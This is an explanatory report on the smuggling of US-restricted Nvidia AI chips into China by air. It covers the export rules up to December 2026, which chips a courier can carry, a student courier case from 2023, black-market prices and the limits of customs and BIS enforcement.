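# Smuggling of AI chips by air travel and the profits behind it

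## What the export rules restrict, and which AI hardware fits in a suitcase

AI chip smugglers bring American-designed processors into China in breach of US export controls, which forbid sending an item to a given country or buyer without a government licence. The trade developed after October 2022, when the United States cut Chinese buyers off from the most powerful of these chips. Much of it goes by air, with some chips carried in couriers' luggage and much larger quantities flown as cargo under false papers. Most of the criminal cases are still unproven.

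An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that does a very large number of calculations at once. An ordinary computer processor works quickly through a few complicated tasks, whereas a neural network requires billions of simple multiplications and additions, most of which can be done at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia first made for computer games, suit this work because colouring millions of pixels also involves many simple calculations at once. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) dates the company's turn towards AI to 2012, when researchers in Toronto used its chips to train AlexNet, a program that could recognise what was in a photograph. Only a few companies can manufacture such chips, and the fast memory that sits beside the processor is also scarce, so supply has lagged behind demand everywhere, not only in China.

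Chinese buyers have domestic alternatives, but they are weaker. By common estimates, Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. Nvidia also has an advantage in software, because most AI programs run on CUDA, its programming system, and moving them to another maker's chip takes engineers time. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has put China's AI market at $50 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

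The export rules closely follow the generations of Nvidia's data-centre chips. The A100 belongs to the Ampere generation, the H100 and H200 to Hopper, and the B200 and B300 to Blackwell. Rubin is the newest generation.

### The rules from 2022 to December 2026

The US government imposed the first restriction in August 2022, when it told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the A100, the H100 or any system containing them to China (including Hong Kong and Macau) or Russia, according to the company's quarterly filing of August 2026. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued a general rule on advanced chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised that rule a year later.

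The 2022 rule restricted chips that exceeded limits on both how fast they calculate and how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China that exchanged data more slowly. The October 2023 rule dropped the limit on data exchange, and both versions became restricted. So did several lesser products, including the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that Nvidia had launched at $1,599.

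The card is covered because of how the threshold is calculated. Regulators work out a chip's "total processing performance", or TPP, by multiplying the trillions of operations it can do each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is nearly 16,000. The main threshold in the 2023 rule is 4,800, and the A100 scores about 5,000 and the RTX 4090 about 5,300. A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the chip's area. It covers small but efficient chips such as the L4, which a buyer could otherwise combine in large numbers.

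The 2023 rule also applied beyond China. Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced GPUs to about 40 countries, and to companies with a Chinese parent anywhere in the world, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand were not among the 40, so a company there with no Chinese parent could buy an H100 without a licence, provided the seller did not know that it would go on to China. This matters because many smuggling cases begin with an ordinary purchase in Southeast Asia.

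In 2025 the US government twice moved to restrict chips that had been legal to export. In January the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for data-centre chips worldwide. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and announced in May that it would withdraw it. In April the Trump administration began requiring a licence to export the H20, a slowed-down Hopper chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on unsold stock and purchase commitments. The government began granting H20 licences in August. US officials said they expected the government to receive at least 15% of the revenue from these licensed sales, though Nvidia noted in May 2026 that no published regulation required it.

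Washington then loosened the rules for a much stronger chip, the H200. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and on 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law. Officials now consider a licence case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 TPP and moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second to and from its memory. The H200 is within both limits, at about 16,000 TPP and 4,800 gigabytes a second, while the B200 exceeds both, at roughly 36,000 and 8,000.

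A courier with a card in a bag could not meet the conditions for legal export. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers for use in the United States, the recipient must screen its own users, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so testing requires importing them into the United States first, at a 25% tariff. The case-by-case policy also covers only exports from the United States. An application to send an H200 to China from Singapore or Bangkok still faces a "presumption of denial", meaning that BIS expects to refuse it.

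Legal sales started slowly, partly because China itself blocked imports, and then jumped. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. On 17 November the company said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason, The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports. The policy did not change, and three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H200 the most advanced chip that China may buy, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump has suggested Blackwell sales might follow in two or three years, once those chips are no longer the best available.

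The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk that chips sent there will end up in China, but exempts shipments to American-owned users, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule's other main purpose is to limit Chinese companies' use of restricted chips over the internet. A data centre abroad now needs licensed chips if it provides such companies with more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* cites a TechCrunch calculation that this is the power of about 750 H100s.

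| Product | Position for sale to China, early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| B200, B300, GB200 racks, Rubin | BIS presumes denial; Washington has approved no Blackwell sales |
| H200 | Case by case from the United States, presumption of denial from elsewhere; Nvidia stopped shipping in November |
| A100, H100 | Need a licence; both score low enough for case-by-case review on the H200's terms |
| H20 | Needs a licence since April 2025; Washington has granted some |
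| RTX 4090, RTX 5090, RTX 6000 Pro | Above the 2023 threshold, so under control although they are graphics cards |
| Slower gaming and workstation cards | No licence needed; Nvidia still ships them |

### Two different offences

News reports use the word "smuggling" for two offences that have little to do with each other.

US export rules cover a chip's first export, its re-export from a third country and its transfer from one holder to another within a country, so they still apply after the chip leaves the US. If a firm in Singapore lawfully buys an H100 and an employee then flies it to Shenzhen without a licence, the flight breaches US export law, even if the employee pays every tax due on arrival.

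The other is evasion of Chinese import tax. China charges value-added tax on imports, at 13% for most goods, and a person who brings in goods for resale without declaring them avoids it. Chinese customs officers enforce this law but have no duty to enforce American licensing. Chinese law does not forbid selling the chips that the United States restricts, so a trader in Shenzhen commits no offence there by offering an H100 for sale, although the Chinese authorities have at times discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's products.

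A traveller can break Chinese customs law, American export controls, or both on a single trip. Someone who hides mid-range gaming cards to avoid import tax has broken Chinese law but may not have broken American law, since Nvidia can sell such cards to China freely. When Chinese customs announces that it has seized "graphics cards" from a passenger, whether the case involves export controls depends on the model. Some announcements omit the model number, so readers can easily count a case as export-control smuggling when it may only be tax evasion.

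### What a traveller can lift

Nvidia sells its processors in very different packages. The sizes and weights below are rounded from its published specifications where available. Nvidia does not publish a weight for the bare module, and the baseboard figure is approximate. It sets launch prices for graphics cards but publishes no list prices for data-centre products, so the prices given for those are typical US quotes from 2023 to 2025.

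| Unit | Size and weight | Approximate US price | What it needs to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics card (RTX 4090, RTX 5090) | 30 by 14 cm, about 2 kg | $1,600 to $2,000 at launch | An ordinary desktop computer |
| Plug-in accelerator (H100 PCIe) | 27 by 11 cm, about 1.2 kg | $25,000 to $30,000 | A server with a standard slot and strong fans |
| Bare GPU module (H100 SXM, B200) | About the size of a paperback; a few kilograms at most with its heat sink | $25,000 and up | A matching baseboard and server |
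| Eight-GPU baseboard (H100) | About 30 kg | $200,000 or more | A matching server |
| Eight-GPU server (DGX H100) | 36 by 48 by 90 cm, about 130 kg | Around $300,000 | A data-centre rack, power and cooling |
| Full rack (GB200 NVL72, 72 GPUs) | About 1.4 tonnes | Around $3 million | A data centre with liquid cooling |

Airlines commonly allow 23 kg for a checked bag, and most will not accept one above 32 kg. The graphics card and the plug-in accelerator are well within those limits, and both can be put to work on arrival because they fit a standard slot that computer makers everywhere use. The same is true of the RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card that costs roughly $8,500.

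A traveller could easily carry a bare module, but it has no standard connector. It presses into a socket on a baseboard that holds eight modules, and the baseboard fits only a server with the right power supply and cooling. A single module is therefore mainly of interest as a spare part to someone who already owns such a server and needs to repair it. The whole baseboard needs the same kind of server, and its weight alone puts it near the upper limit for a checked bag, so anything larger has to travel as cargo.

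The value of a trip also depends on weight. At these prices, an H100 card is worth more than $20,000 a kilogram, a complete H100 server about $2,300, and a gaming card roughly $1,000. The plug-in accelerator is the only product in the table that is light, very valuable and ready to use.

Plug-in cards are a shrinking part of what Nvidia sells. A large AI model does not fit in the memory of one GPU, so developers have to spread the work across many, and the chips then spend much of their time exchanging results. An H100 card in a standard slot can move about 128 gigabytes a second, while an H100 module on a baseboard has direct links to its neighbours that run at 900. With Blackwell, Nvidia doubled the speed of those links and extended them across all 72 GPUs in a rack. Each B200 draws around 1,000 watts, more than the cooling in an ordinary computer can remove, and there is no plug-in version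 of the B200 or B300. The company's accounts reflect the same move towards complete systems. Nvidia gave the transition from Hopper baseboard systems to broader Blackwell data-centre products as one reason its gross margin fell from 75.0% to 71.1% in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026).

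The data-centre Blackwell chips that the US restricts most tightly come mostly in units too heavy for a passenger to lift. That leaves couriers with older accelerators and cards for desktop computers. Nvidia makes the H200, an older accelerator, as a plug-in card as well as a module. The RTX 5090 and RTX 6000 Pro are desktop cards that use Blackwell designs, but they have slower memory than the data-centre versions and lack direct links between chips.

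### Luggage and cargo

Hand-carrying means taking goods across a border in a traveller's own cabin or checked bags. The chips have no separate shipping papers. The traveller is responsible for them at both departure and arrival, including declaring them, and the baggage allowance limits how many they can carry.

Air freight is cargo that flies without an accompanying passenger. A shipper usually books the space through a freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport and customs papers for other people's goods. The papers state the shipment's contents, value and recipient. A 130 kg server is a routine load. Smugglers who use this route falsify the papers by misdescribing the goods or naming a false final buyer. They often send the shipment first to a third country where the sale looks legitimate, and then on to China, a practice called transshipment. A courier with a suitcase can also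 travel through a third country.

Both kinds of cargo may travel in the hold of the same passenger aircraft, and a headline about someone who "flew" chips to China could refer to either. The same licence requirement applies to both, because it depends on the chip, the destination and the buyer, not on how the chip travels.

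## 2022 to 2024: the first black market and the student who flew six chips from Singapore

For the first year of the controls, China's largest technology companies had little need for smugglers because they could still buy the A800 and H800 legally. Tencent, Alibaba and others bought large quantities. The early black market served people who wanted a few A100s and had no authorised seller to buy them from. Their numbers grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when start-ups and university departments began looking for their own processors.

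### Huaqiangbei in 2023

Many of the sellers worked in Huaqiangbei, a district of electronics markets in Shenzhen, across the border from Hong Kong. *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips* (Ye, Kirton and Lin, 2023), a Reuters report, describes how the trade worked there. No shop in SEG Plaza, a skyscraper with ten floors of electronics stalls, advertised the A100, but two vendors said, when asked discreetly, that they could supply small numbers at $20,000 each, double the usual price. The markup, meaning the extra charged in China as a percentage of the US price, was therefore 100%.

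Other quotes from that summer were a little lower. Ivan Lau, co-founder of the Hong Kong start-up Pantheon Lab, wanted two to four cards and had offers at HK$150,000 ($19,150) each. A seller in Shanghai asked 125,000 yuan, about $17,400, according to Lim (2023), in *Thriving underground market for high-end chips in China after US export ban*. These are asking prices, and buyers may have bargained them down. Some sales did go through. Vinci Chow, an economics lecturer at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told Reuters his department had bought four A100s from local vendors for research.

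The ten vendors who spoke to Ye and colleagues said they mainly got surplus chips that reached the market after Nvidia had shipped large orders to big American firms, or imported chips through companies registered in places such as India, Taiwan and Singapore. Their customers were app developers, start-ups, researchers and gamers, and one vendor also mentioned Chinese local authorities. All bought in small numbers. The research firm TrendForce estimated at the time that a model like OpenAI's GPT would need more than 30,000 A100s, but a handful is enough to run an existing model or adapt it to a new task.

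The vendors offered no support from Nvidia, and some warned that other vendors were passing off refurbished chips as A100s. Shopkeepers in Huaqiangbei told Lim that a Chinese-made chip was a safer purchase, although they admitted it was slower. The H100 had been on the market only since March 2023 and was much harder to find. Only one of the ten vendors claimed they could get it.

The ban accounted for only part of the markup, because legal chips were expensive in China too. The Shanghai seller who wanted 125,000 yuan for an A100 wanted 108,000 for a legal A800, only 14% less. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs Are Selling for up to $70,000 in China* reports that the A800's price had risen 20% almost overnight on rumours that Washington would restrict it, and that some sellers wanted as much as 500,000 yuan for a chip that was presumably the H800. Scarcity and fear of further restrictions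 were raising all prices. But a smuggler earns the difference between the price in China and the price abroad, whatever causes it, and on an A100 that difference was roughly $7,000 to $10,000.

As rumoured, the October 2023 rule cut off companies that had relied on the A800 and H800. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist (2025) argue that the rule substantially increased the incentive to smuggle. The best-known courier case dates from the same autumn.

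### Six chips in a student's luggage

In July 2024, Raffaele Huang of The Wall Street Journal reported that a 26-year-old Chinese student had flown home from Singapore in autumn 2023 with six Nvidia AI chips in his luggage. Each was about the size of a Nintendo Switch. Nobody stopped him at either airport. In China he received $100 for each chip, or $600 in all.

"I'm glad I was able to do something for my country," the student said, according to Semafor's *China’s underground AI chip market* (2024). He said he had also made a little extra money, and he was willing to do it again.

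The accounts that followed the Journal's story name neither the student nor whoever asked him to carry the chips. They also differ on the hardware. *Nvidia AI GPUs Are Flowing Into China Through Underground Network* identifies the chips as A100s and dates the flight to November, while Semafor mentions only Nvidia chips worth tens of thousands of dollars each. The comparison with a games console suggests plug-in cards, which are only slightly longer than a Switch. Six of them weigh around 7 kg, well within a checked-baggage allowance.

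The same Journal story describes a broker in Singapore known as "Brother Jiang". None of these accounts connects him to the student. TweakTown's *There's an underground network smuggling NVIDIA AI GPUs into China* describes Jiang as a middleman who finds processors and servers for Chinese customers through his contacts at distributors and system integrators, the companies that assemble servers from parts. He also arranges the transport and the customs paperwork, and he turns down large orders to keep his deals anonymous. Williams, in *The blackmarket for Nvidia H100, A100 AI GPUs is exploding*, describes what appears to be the same broker and adds that he leaves product details off the papers. Since he handles customs paperwork, at least some of his goods travel as declared cargo, an arrangement that a student carrying chips in a suitcase does not need.

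The Journal's reporters also examined customs filings and other records that showed Chinese buyers purchasing Nvidia chips on the underground market. Those records support the article's account of the overall trade, but the published evidence for the flight is the student's own word. His story is plausible, and he did not obviously benefit from telling it, but no court or customs agency has confirmed it.

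### How his pay became a customs declaration

The student's fee was $100 per chip, according to the Journal, and Semafor likewise reports that he received $600 for carrying six. Several technology sites wrongly reported the $100 as the value he declared at customs. Shilov wrote in *Underground network smuggles Nvidia's AI GPUs into China despite US sanctions*, for Tom's Hardware, that the student had declared the cards at $100 each and that this low figure had raised no suspicion in Singapore or China. TweakTown repeated the claim and listed Tom's Hardware among its sources. The mistake is easy to make because the retellings compare the $100 with the chips' much higher market value, and the same comparison would fit an undervalued customs form.

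The error changes what the case shows about customs. If the student had declared a $20,000 chip at $100, he would have committed a separate offence by lying on the form, and officers would have accepted an absurd figure. The correct version does not indicate that he declared anything or that an officer ever saw the chips, so there may have been no form. Because the $100 was a wage, it is not evidence of how smugglers value goods on customs forms.

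### What the student earned and what others kept

His fee was tiny compared with the value of the chips, which is uncertain because accounts disagree on the model. If they were A100s, six were worth $104,000 to $120,000 at prices quoted in mid-2023. If they were H100s, six were worth at most about $336,000. This estimate is based on servers with eight H100s, which cost up to 3.2 million yuan in China in late 2023, or about $56,000 per chip. A loose chip would have cost less, because the server price includes other parts.

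| | If the six were A100s | If they were H100s (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|
| Value in China | $104,000 to $120,000 | about $336,000 |
| Usual cost outside China | about $60,000 | $150,000 to $180,000 |
| Difference | $44,000 to $60,000 | $156,000 to $186,000 |
| The student's fee | $600 | $600 |
| Fee as a share of the value | 0.5% to 0.6% | about 0.2% |
| Fee as a share of the difference | 1.0% to 1.4% | 0.3% to 0.4% |

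About 99% of the difference therefore went to whoever supplied the chips in Singapore, whoever sold them in China and any broker in between. How they divided it is unknown, and they also had costs, but the student's pay added little to them. He was flying home anyway, so nobody had to buy him a ticket, and carrying a bag takes no special skill.

The owner of the chips bore most of the financial risk. If customs had seized six A100s, the owner would have lost about $60,000. A successful trip would have earned about that much at the highest quoted prices and somewhat less at the lowest. The student could lose only his $600, unless the owner held him responsible for the chips.

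His legal position was worse than the owner's, because he carried the goods through both airports. The trip required a US licence, and Grunewald and Fist explain that criminal penalties apply when someone breaks the export rules wilfully. His remark about helping his country suggests that he knew the chips were restricted. American prosecutors would have had great difficulty reaching a student who lived in Singapore and travelled to China, and there is no report that anyone charged him. Chinese import tax was the more immediate danger. If he walked past the customs desk without declaring the chips, he was the one evading the 13% tax, which on $60,000 of goods is $7,800, or 13 times what he earned.

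The final buyer took the remaining risk, that a chip sold without a warranty would turn out to be faulty or fake.

### Larger sellers and falling prices in 2024

The student was a small part of the market the Journal described. Its reporters found more than 70 distributors openly advertising what they said were restricted Nvidia chips, and many took orders for delivery within weeks. One distributor in Beijing said he received dozens of chips a month and that "there is always a way" to bring them in. At 50 chips a month, he would need 50 years to obtain the 30,000 A100s in TrendForce's estimate. Semafor concluded that the quantities were too small for a technology giant but could supply a start-up or a research institute.

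Some of these sellers asked about $300,000 for complete eight-chip servers, which no passenger can carry. In 2024, Reuters reported in *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro, Dell servers* that universities and research institutes had obtained newly banned chips through resellers, inside servers made by Dell and Super Micro. That year, vendors in Shenzhen told The New York Times that they were moving hundreds or thousands of banned chips, and one said he had arranged a single shipment worth $103 million, according to GZERO Media's *How China smuggles sought-after chips*. Vendors have reasons to exaggerate, but the reports of 2023 had involved tens of chips at a time, as Grunewald and Fist note, and those of 2024 involved hundreds or thousands.

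Single cards did not disappear from the market. When Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces in late 2024, they found 75 listings for individual restricted cards and 57 for servers, some of them probably fake. (Their median estimate for all smuggling in 2024 is about 140,000 chips, within a very wide range.)

Prices fell as the trade grew. Most of the 2024 figures come from Ryan McMorrow and Eleanor Olcott of the Financial Times, whose findings TrendForce's *China Bypasses Restrictions to Acquire NVIDIA Chips* (2024) summarises. Dollar conversions of yuan prices are approximate.

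| When | What | Asking price in China | Approximate markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | A100, Huaqiangbei (Ye and colleagues) | $20,000 | 100% |
| July 2023 | A100, online (Lim) | 125,000 yuan ($17,400) | 75% |
| After October 2023 | Server with eight H100s (TrendForce) | up to 3.2 million yuan ($450,000) | 50% |
| July 2024 | Server with eight chips, model not given (Semafor) | $300,000 | none, if they were H100s |
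| September 2024 | Server with eight H100s (TrendForce) | 2.5 million yuan ($350,000) | 17% |
| September 2024 | H100, Huaqiangbei (TrendForce) | $23,000 to $30,000 | 15% to 30% |
| September 2024 | H100, online (TrendForce) | $31,000 to $33,000 | 43% to 55% |

The markups for servers assume a US price of about $300,000. Those for single H100s assume an official price of $20,000 to $23,000, from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China*. The cheapest H100s in Huaqiangbei carried no markup over the $25,000 or more that many American buyers paid. Grunewald and Fist reviewed press reports up to 2024 and found that the median smuggled chip sold for 30% above its list price.

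Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H100 GPU black market prices drop in China* attributes the fall to better supply and to buyers waiting for the upcoming H200. Both causes lay largely outside China. Nvidia was making more chips, so smugglers could buy them more easily. Charlie Chai, an analyst in Shanghai, had told Ye and colleagues in 2023 that the markups could collapse, but he expected this to happen because many Chinese AI start-ups would give up.

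Even the lower markup was enough to cover a courier's fee. Six H100s bought at $25,000 each and resold for 30% more would bring in $45,000 above their cost, 75 times what the student earned.

### Why renting was cheaper in China

The Financial Times also found that four small Chinese cloud companies charged about $6 an hour to rent a server with eight A100s, while a similar server in the United States cost about $10. This seems odd, because renting should have cost more in China if chips were so scarce there that people smuggled them in.

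Industry sources told the newspaper that the low price might reflect plentiful supply, and smuggling may well have contributed to it. But the price is weak evidence of how much smuggling contributed, because the A100 was an old chip by then. Nvidia had sold it since 2020, and Grunewald and Fist point out that Chinese companies could have stockpiled it before the October 2022 ban. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* says it is unclear how the chips entered the country.

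The four companies also seem not to have paid the Huaqiangbei prices of 2023. A server rented out at $6 an hour all year brings in about $52,600. Eight A100s at $20,000 each cost $160,000, so the chips alone would take three years to pay for themselves, not counting electricity or the rest of the machine. At the normal price of $10,000 each, they would take a year and a half. The companies had probably bought early or cheaply, or had stopped expecting to recover what they paid.

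A company that already owns a server should ignore the purchase price when deciding what rent to accept. An eight-A100 server draws at most about 6.5 kilowatts, and the electricity costs well under a dollar an hour. Renting it out at $6 an hour is therefore better than leaving it idle, even if the owner never recovers what it paid. A black-market price, by contrast, is what someone will pay to bring one more chip into the country, and buyers in 2024 mostly wanted the newer H100. A company training a large model also needs many linked servers under its own control, so a low hourly rate on a single old one is of little help.

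Large companies were reluctant to use smuggled chips because they had to think about regulators, a source told the Financial Times, while small providers worried less. Alibaba and ByteDance charged two to four times as much as the small providers for A100 servers, or roughly $12 to $24 an hour, and advertised stability and security. After discounts, their rates were similar to those of Amazon's cloud business, which charged $15 to $32, according to Tom's Hardware. The $6 rate was therefore the low end of the Chinese market, where small companies with hardware of uncertain origin competed for customers who did not ask where the chips came from.

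## What customs officers check when a traveller carries chips

The student who flew six chips home from Singapore said nobody stopped him at either airport. He needed a US licence, but no officer on his route was responsible for checking that he had one. Unlike the student, a courier who starts in Los Angeles needs an export declaration under US law before the chips leave, but departing passengers there do not pass a customs desk on the way to the gate.

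### Leaving the United States

Anyone who exports a controlled accelerator from the United States to China must get a licence and file a record called Electronic Export Information. The record names the buyer and seller, describes the goods, gives their quantity and value, and identifies the licence. The Census Bureau uses these records for trade statistics, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses them to enforce export controls, according to BIS's *Export Clearance Requirements and Authorities*.

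For most goods, the duty to file begins at $2,500. There is no minimum for exports that need a licence or for goods on the US control list that are going to China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. The US Code of Federal Regulations applies the duty to "any mode of transportation", so one H100 in a cabin bag needs the same filing as a pallet of servers. The exporter or a US agent normally has to file before departure.

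Under the eCFR's *Exemptions From the Requirements for the Filing of Electronic Export Information*, travellers do not have to file electronic export information for baggage and personal effects, but only if the goods need no export licence and are not travelling as cargo. Travellers must still be prepared to describe the goods orally if US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) asks.

A stopover does not change the legal destination. If a traveller flies from Los Angeles to Singapore with an H100 meant for a buyer in Shenzhen, US law treats the trip as an export to China. Until November 2026, an H100 that was really staying in Singapore usually needed no licence. Whether the trip was legal could therefore depend on what the traveller planned to do next, which an officer could not learn by looking at the chip. The November rule reduces this problem by extending the licence requirement to most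 shipments to Singapore.

### Why the baggage exception does not cover an accelerator

US export law has "license exceptions", which let people export certain goods without applying for a licence. Two of them seem like they might apply to a traveller carrying a chip.

The first, BAG (short for baggage), lets people leaving the United States take their own belongings to any destination, including equipment for a job or hobby. Under the eCFR's *Baggage (BAG)*, the goods must belong to the traveller or the traveller's family, be for their own use, come in usual and reasonable quantities, and not be for sale. A paid courier fails these conditions because the chips belong to someone else and are going to a buyer.

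A researcher who wants to take their own H100 to Beijing to use it there needs a licence, even with no intention of selling it. The researcher might seem to meet the conditions of the baggage exception (BAG), but the eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* lists the exceptions exporters may use for controlled AI chips going to China and a number of other countries, and BAG is not among them.

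The second exception, TMP, is for temporary exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary imports, exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) (TMP)* generally requires the goods to come back within a year. One clause lets employees travel with tools of their trade that they keep under their control, and another lets companies show products at exhibitions. Neither clause is available for a controlled accelerator going to China, which can be exported under TMP only for inspection, testing, calibration or repair.

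Nobody may use that clause if a customer has already ordered the item, or if the exporter knows the item will stay abroad for longer than the exception allows. It might cover a faulty accelerator sent for repair, but it cannot cover delivery to a buyer. Even for a repair, someone would still have to file the export record, because the chip is on the control list and the destination is China.

The other exceptions on the list serve purposes such as replacing parts and supplying governments, and none is a general permission for travellers. One, for certain advanced chips, requires advance notice to BIS.

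These provisions are older than the rule of November 2026; the most recent dates from the previous August. The law firm Wiley Rein describes the November rule as adding controls on advanced chips (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026), so the rule is unlikely to have opened the baggage exception to them.

### Who could stop the traveller

US officers have broad legal power to search departing travellers. BIS's enforcement officers may inspect, search and detain goods at any US port of exit. They may also question people, stop goods from being loaded, and seize property they have probable cause to believe is subject to forfeiture. Border searches are a recognised exception to the warrant requirement. CBP officers can also examine departing passengers.

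Officers usually have no reason to check one passenger rather than another. Air freight, by contrast, comes with documents that officers can compare with each other and with the goods before the aircraft leaves. A commercial invoice for a controlled chip must carry its export classification and a statement that the buyer may not pass it on without authorisation. For many such chips, the description on the export filing must begin with the code that marks them as advanced computing items. A false statement in these papers can itself be an offence, and investigators have a record of who made it.

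A suitcase comes with none of this unless the traveller files as the law requires. Officers therefore depend on a tip, an existing investigation or a chance inspection to find undeclared chips.

Every passenger goes through airport security, but it does not make up for the gap in customs checks. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) looks for weapons, explosives and other threats to a flight. Computer parts pose no such danger, and people lawfully fly with them every day. Screeners can call the police or CBP if they find something that appears illegal. But taking an accelerator abroad is illegal only if the traveller lacks a required licence, and whether one is required depends on the model, the destination and the recipient, none of which security screening is designed to establish.

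### How many officers BIS has

BIS has a small enforcement staff for a worldwide job. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July 2026 that its enforcement unit had 299 positions and a $122 million budget. Twenty-five of its officials were stationed overseas, according to Kessler's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026). He asked Congress to more than double all three figures. The whole bureau had $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026).

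| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of the whole bureau (Mondaq) | $235 million | $450 million |
| Budget of the enforcement unit (Kessler) | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions (Kessler) | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas (Kessler) | 25 | 65 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security may not get everything it requested for 2027. For 2026, it asked for $303 million and 830 positions (*BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission*, 2025) but received $235 million.

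According to the same submission, each enforcement officer was handling 26 cases on average, plus 19 leads. The agency was asking for money, so it had a reason to describe its staff as overworked, but there is little doubt that it has few agents. BIS employs fewer than 200 special agents, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Atlantic. The Atlantic's sources also said that the Commerce Department had temporarily assigned some agents to protect Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, typically three or four at a time. The department acknowledged the assignments and cited threats against him, and nobody has shown that the assignments delayed a chip case.

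Kessler did not break down the 25 officers by country, so the number in Asia is harder to establish. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reports that the bureau had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025. The later figure of 25 may reflect new postings. Kessler may instead have counted a wider group of staff, since RedState still put the number of special agents overseas at about a dozen in November 2026. The only figure for China is older. In a March 2025 letter, an advocacy group cited reports of two inspection officers for the entire country, according to Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025).

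These officers' work includes visiting foreign buyers to check whether controlled goods are at the location listed in the export papers, and they do not stand at airport gates. A visit can reveal that a company's servers have disappeared, but it is far less suited to catching a passenger with a card or two, since there may be no foreign company on file to visit. Changi, Singapore's main airport, handles more than 65 million passengers a year, so even the 65 overseas officials that Kessler wants could not make up for the absence of local checks.

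More staff at BIS have not always meant more attention to chips. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that BIS grew from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024. BIS used much of its more recent funding to enforce controls on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine and to set up an office for technology supply chains.

The successes Kessler lists are mostly cases against companies, including a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, and a $95 million penalty for Cadence, which makes chip-design software. He also cited an indictment of three people over an alleged multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia. Business on that scale usually leaves invoices and emails that investigators can demand years later, but a courier paid a few hundred dollars may leave very few records.

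### In transit through Singapore or Hong Kong

A courier who starts from Singapore, as the student did, does not have to make an American declaration, because the US filing system covers only goods leaving the United States and its territories. The US licence requirement still applies, but no US officer meets the passenger at departure, and Singapore's officers enforce Singapore's law.

That law does restrict some technology. Under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, exporters need a permit for items on a national list, which largely follows international agreements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate controls on arms and on civilian goods with military uses. The American limits on AI chips are not part of those agreements. Washington adopted them on its own, and a chip does not become illegal to carry out of Singapore simply because the United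 States restricts it. (A particular product might still be on Singapore's list for another reason, such as its encryption functions.)

Tan See Leng, then Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told parliament in February 2025 that Singapore is not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export measures, but that it expects companies to take them into account and will act against those that use deception. A person who lies to a supplier about where servers are going may therefore commit fraud under Singapore law, but a courier who has lied to nobody may have committed no offence there. Malaysia is stricter and has required a permit to export American AI chips since July 2025.

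Hong Kong's position is similar to Singapore's. It has its own list of strategic commodities, and its government says it enforces United Nations sanctions but not those imposed by individual countries. Under the eCFR, an exporter who relies on a US license exception to send certain controlled goods to Hong Kong must first have a Hong Kong import licence or a written statement that none is needed. The United States also treats Hong Kong as part of China for its chip controls, so a courier who flies there from Singapore with an unlicensed H100 has broken US law on landing, even without going on to the mainland.

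In Hong Kong, it is an offence to import or export cargo that is not listed on a manifest, the record of what a ship, aircraft or vehicle is carrying. The maximum penalty is a fine of HK$2 million, about $256,000, and seven years in prison, according to Hong Kong Customs (2026). The offence applies whatever the goods are, so a prosecutor does not have to show that the United States restricts them.

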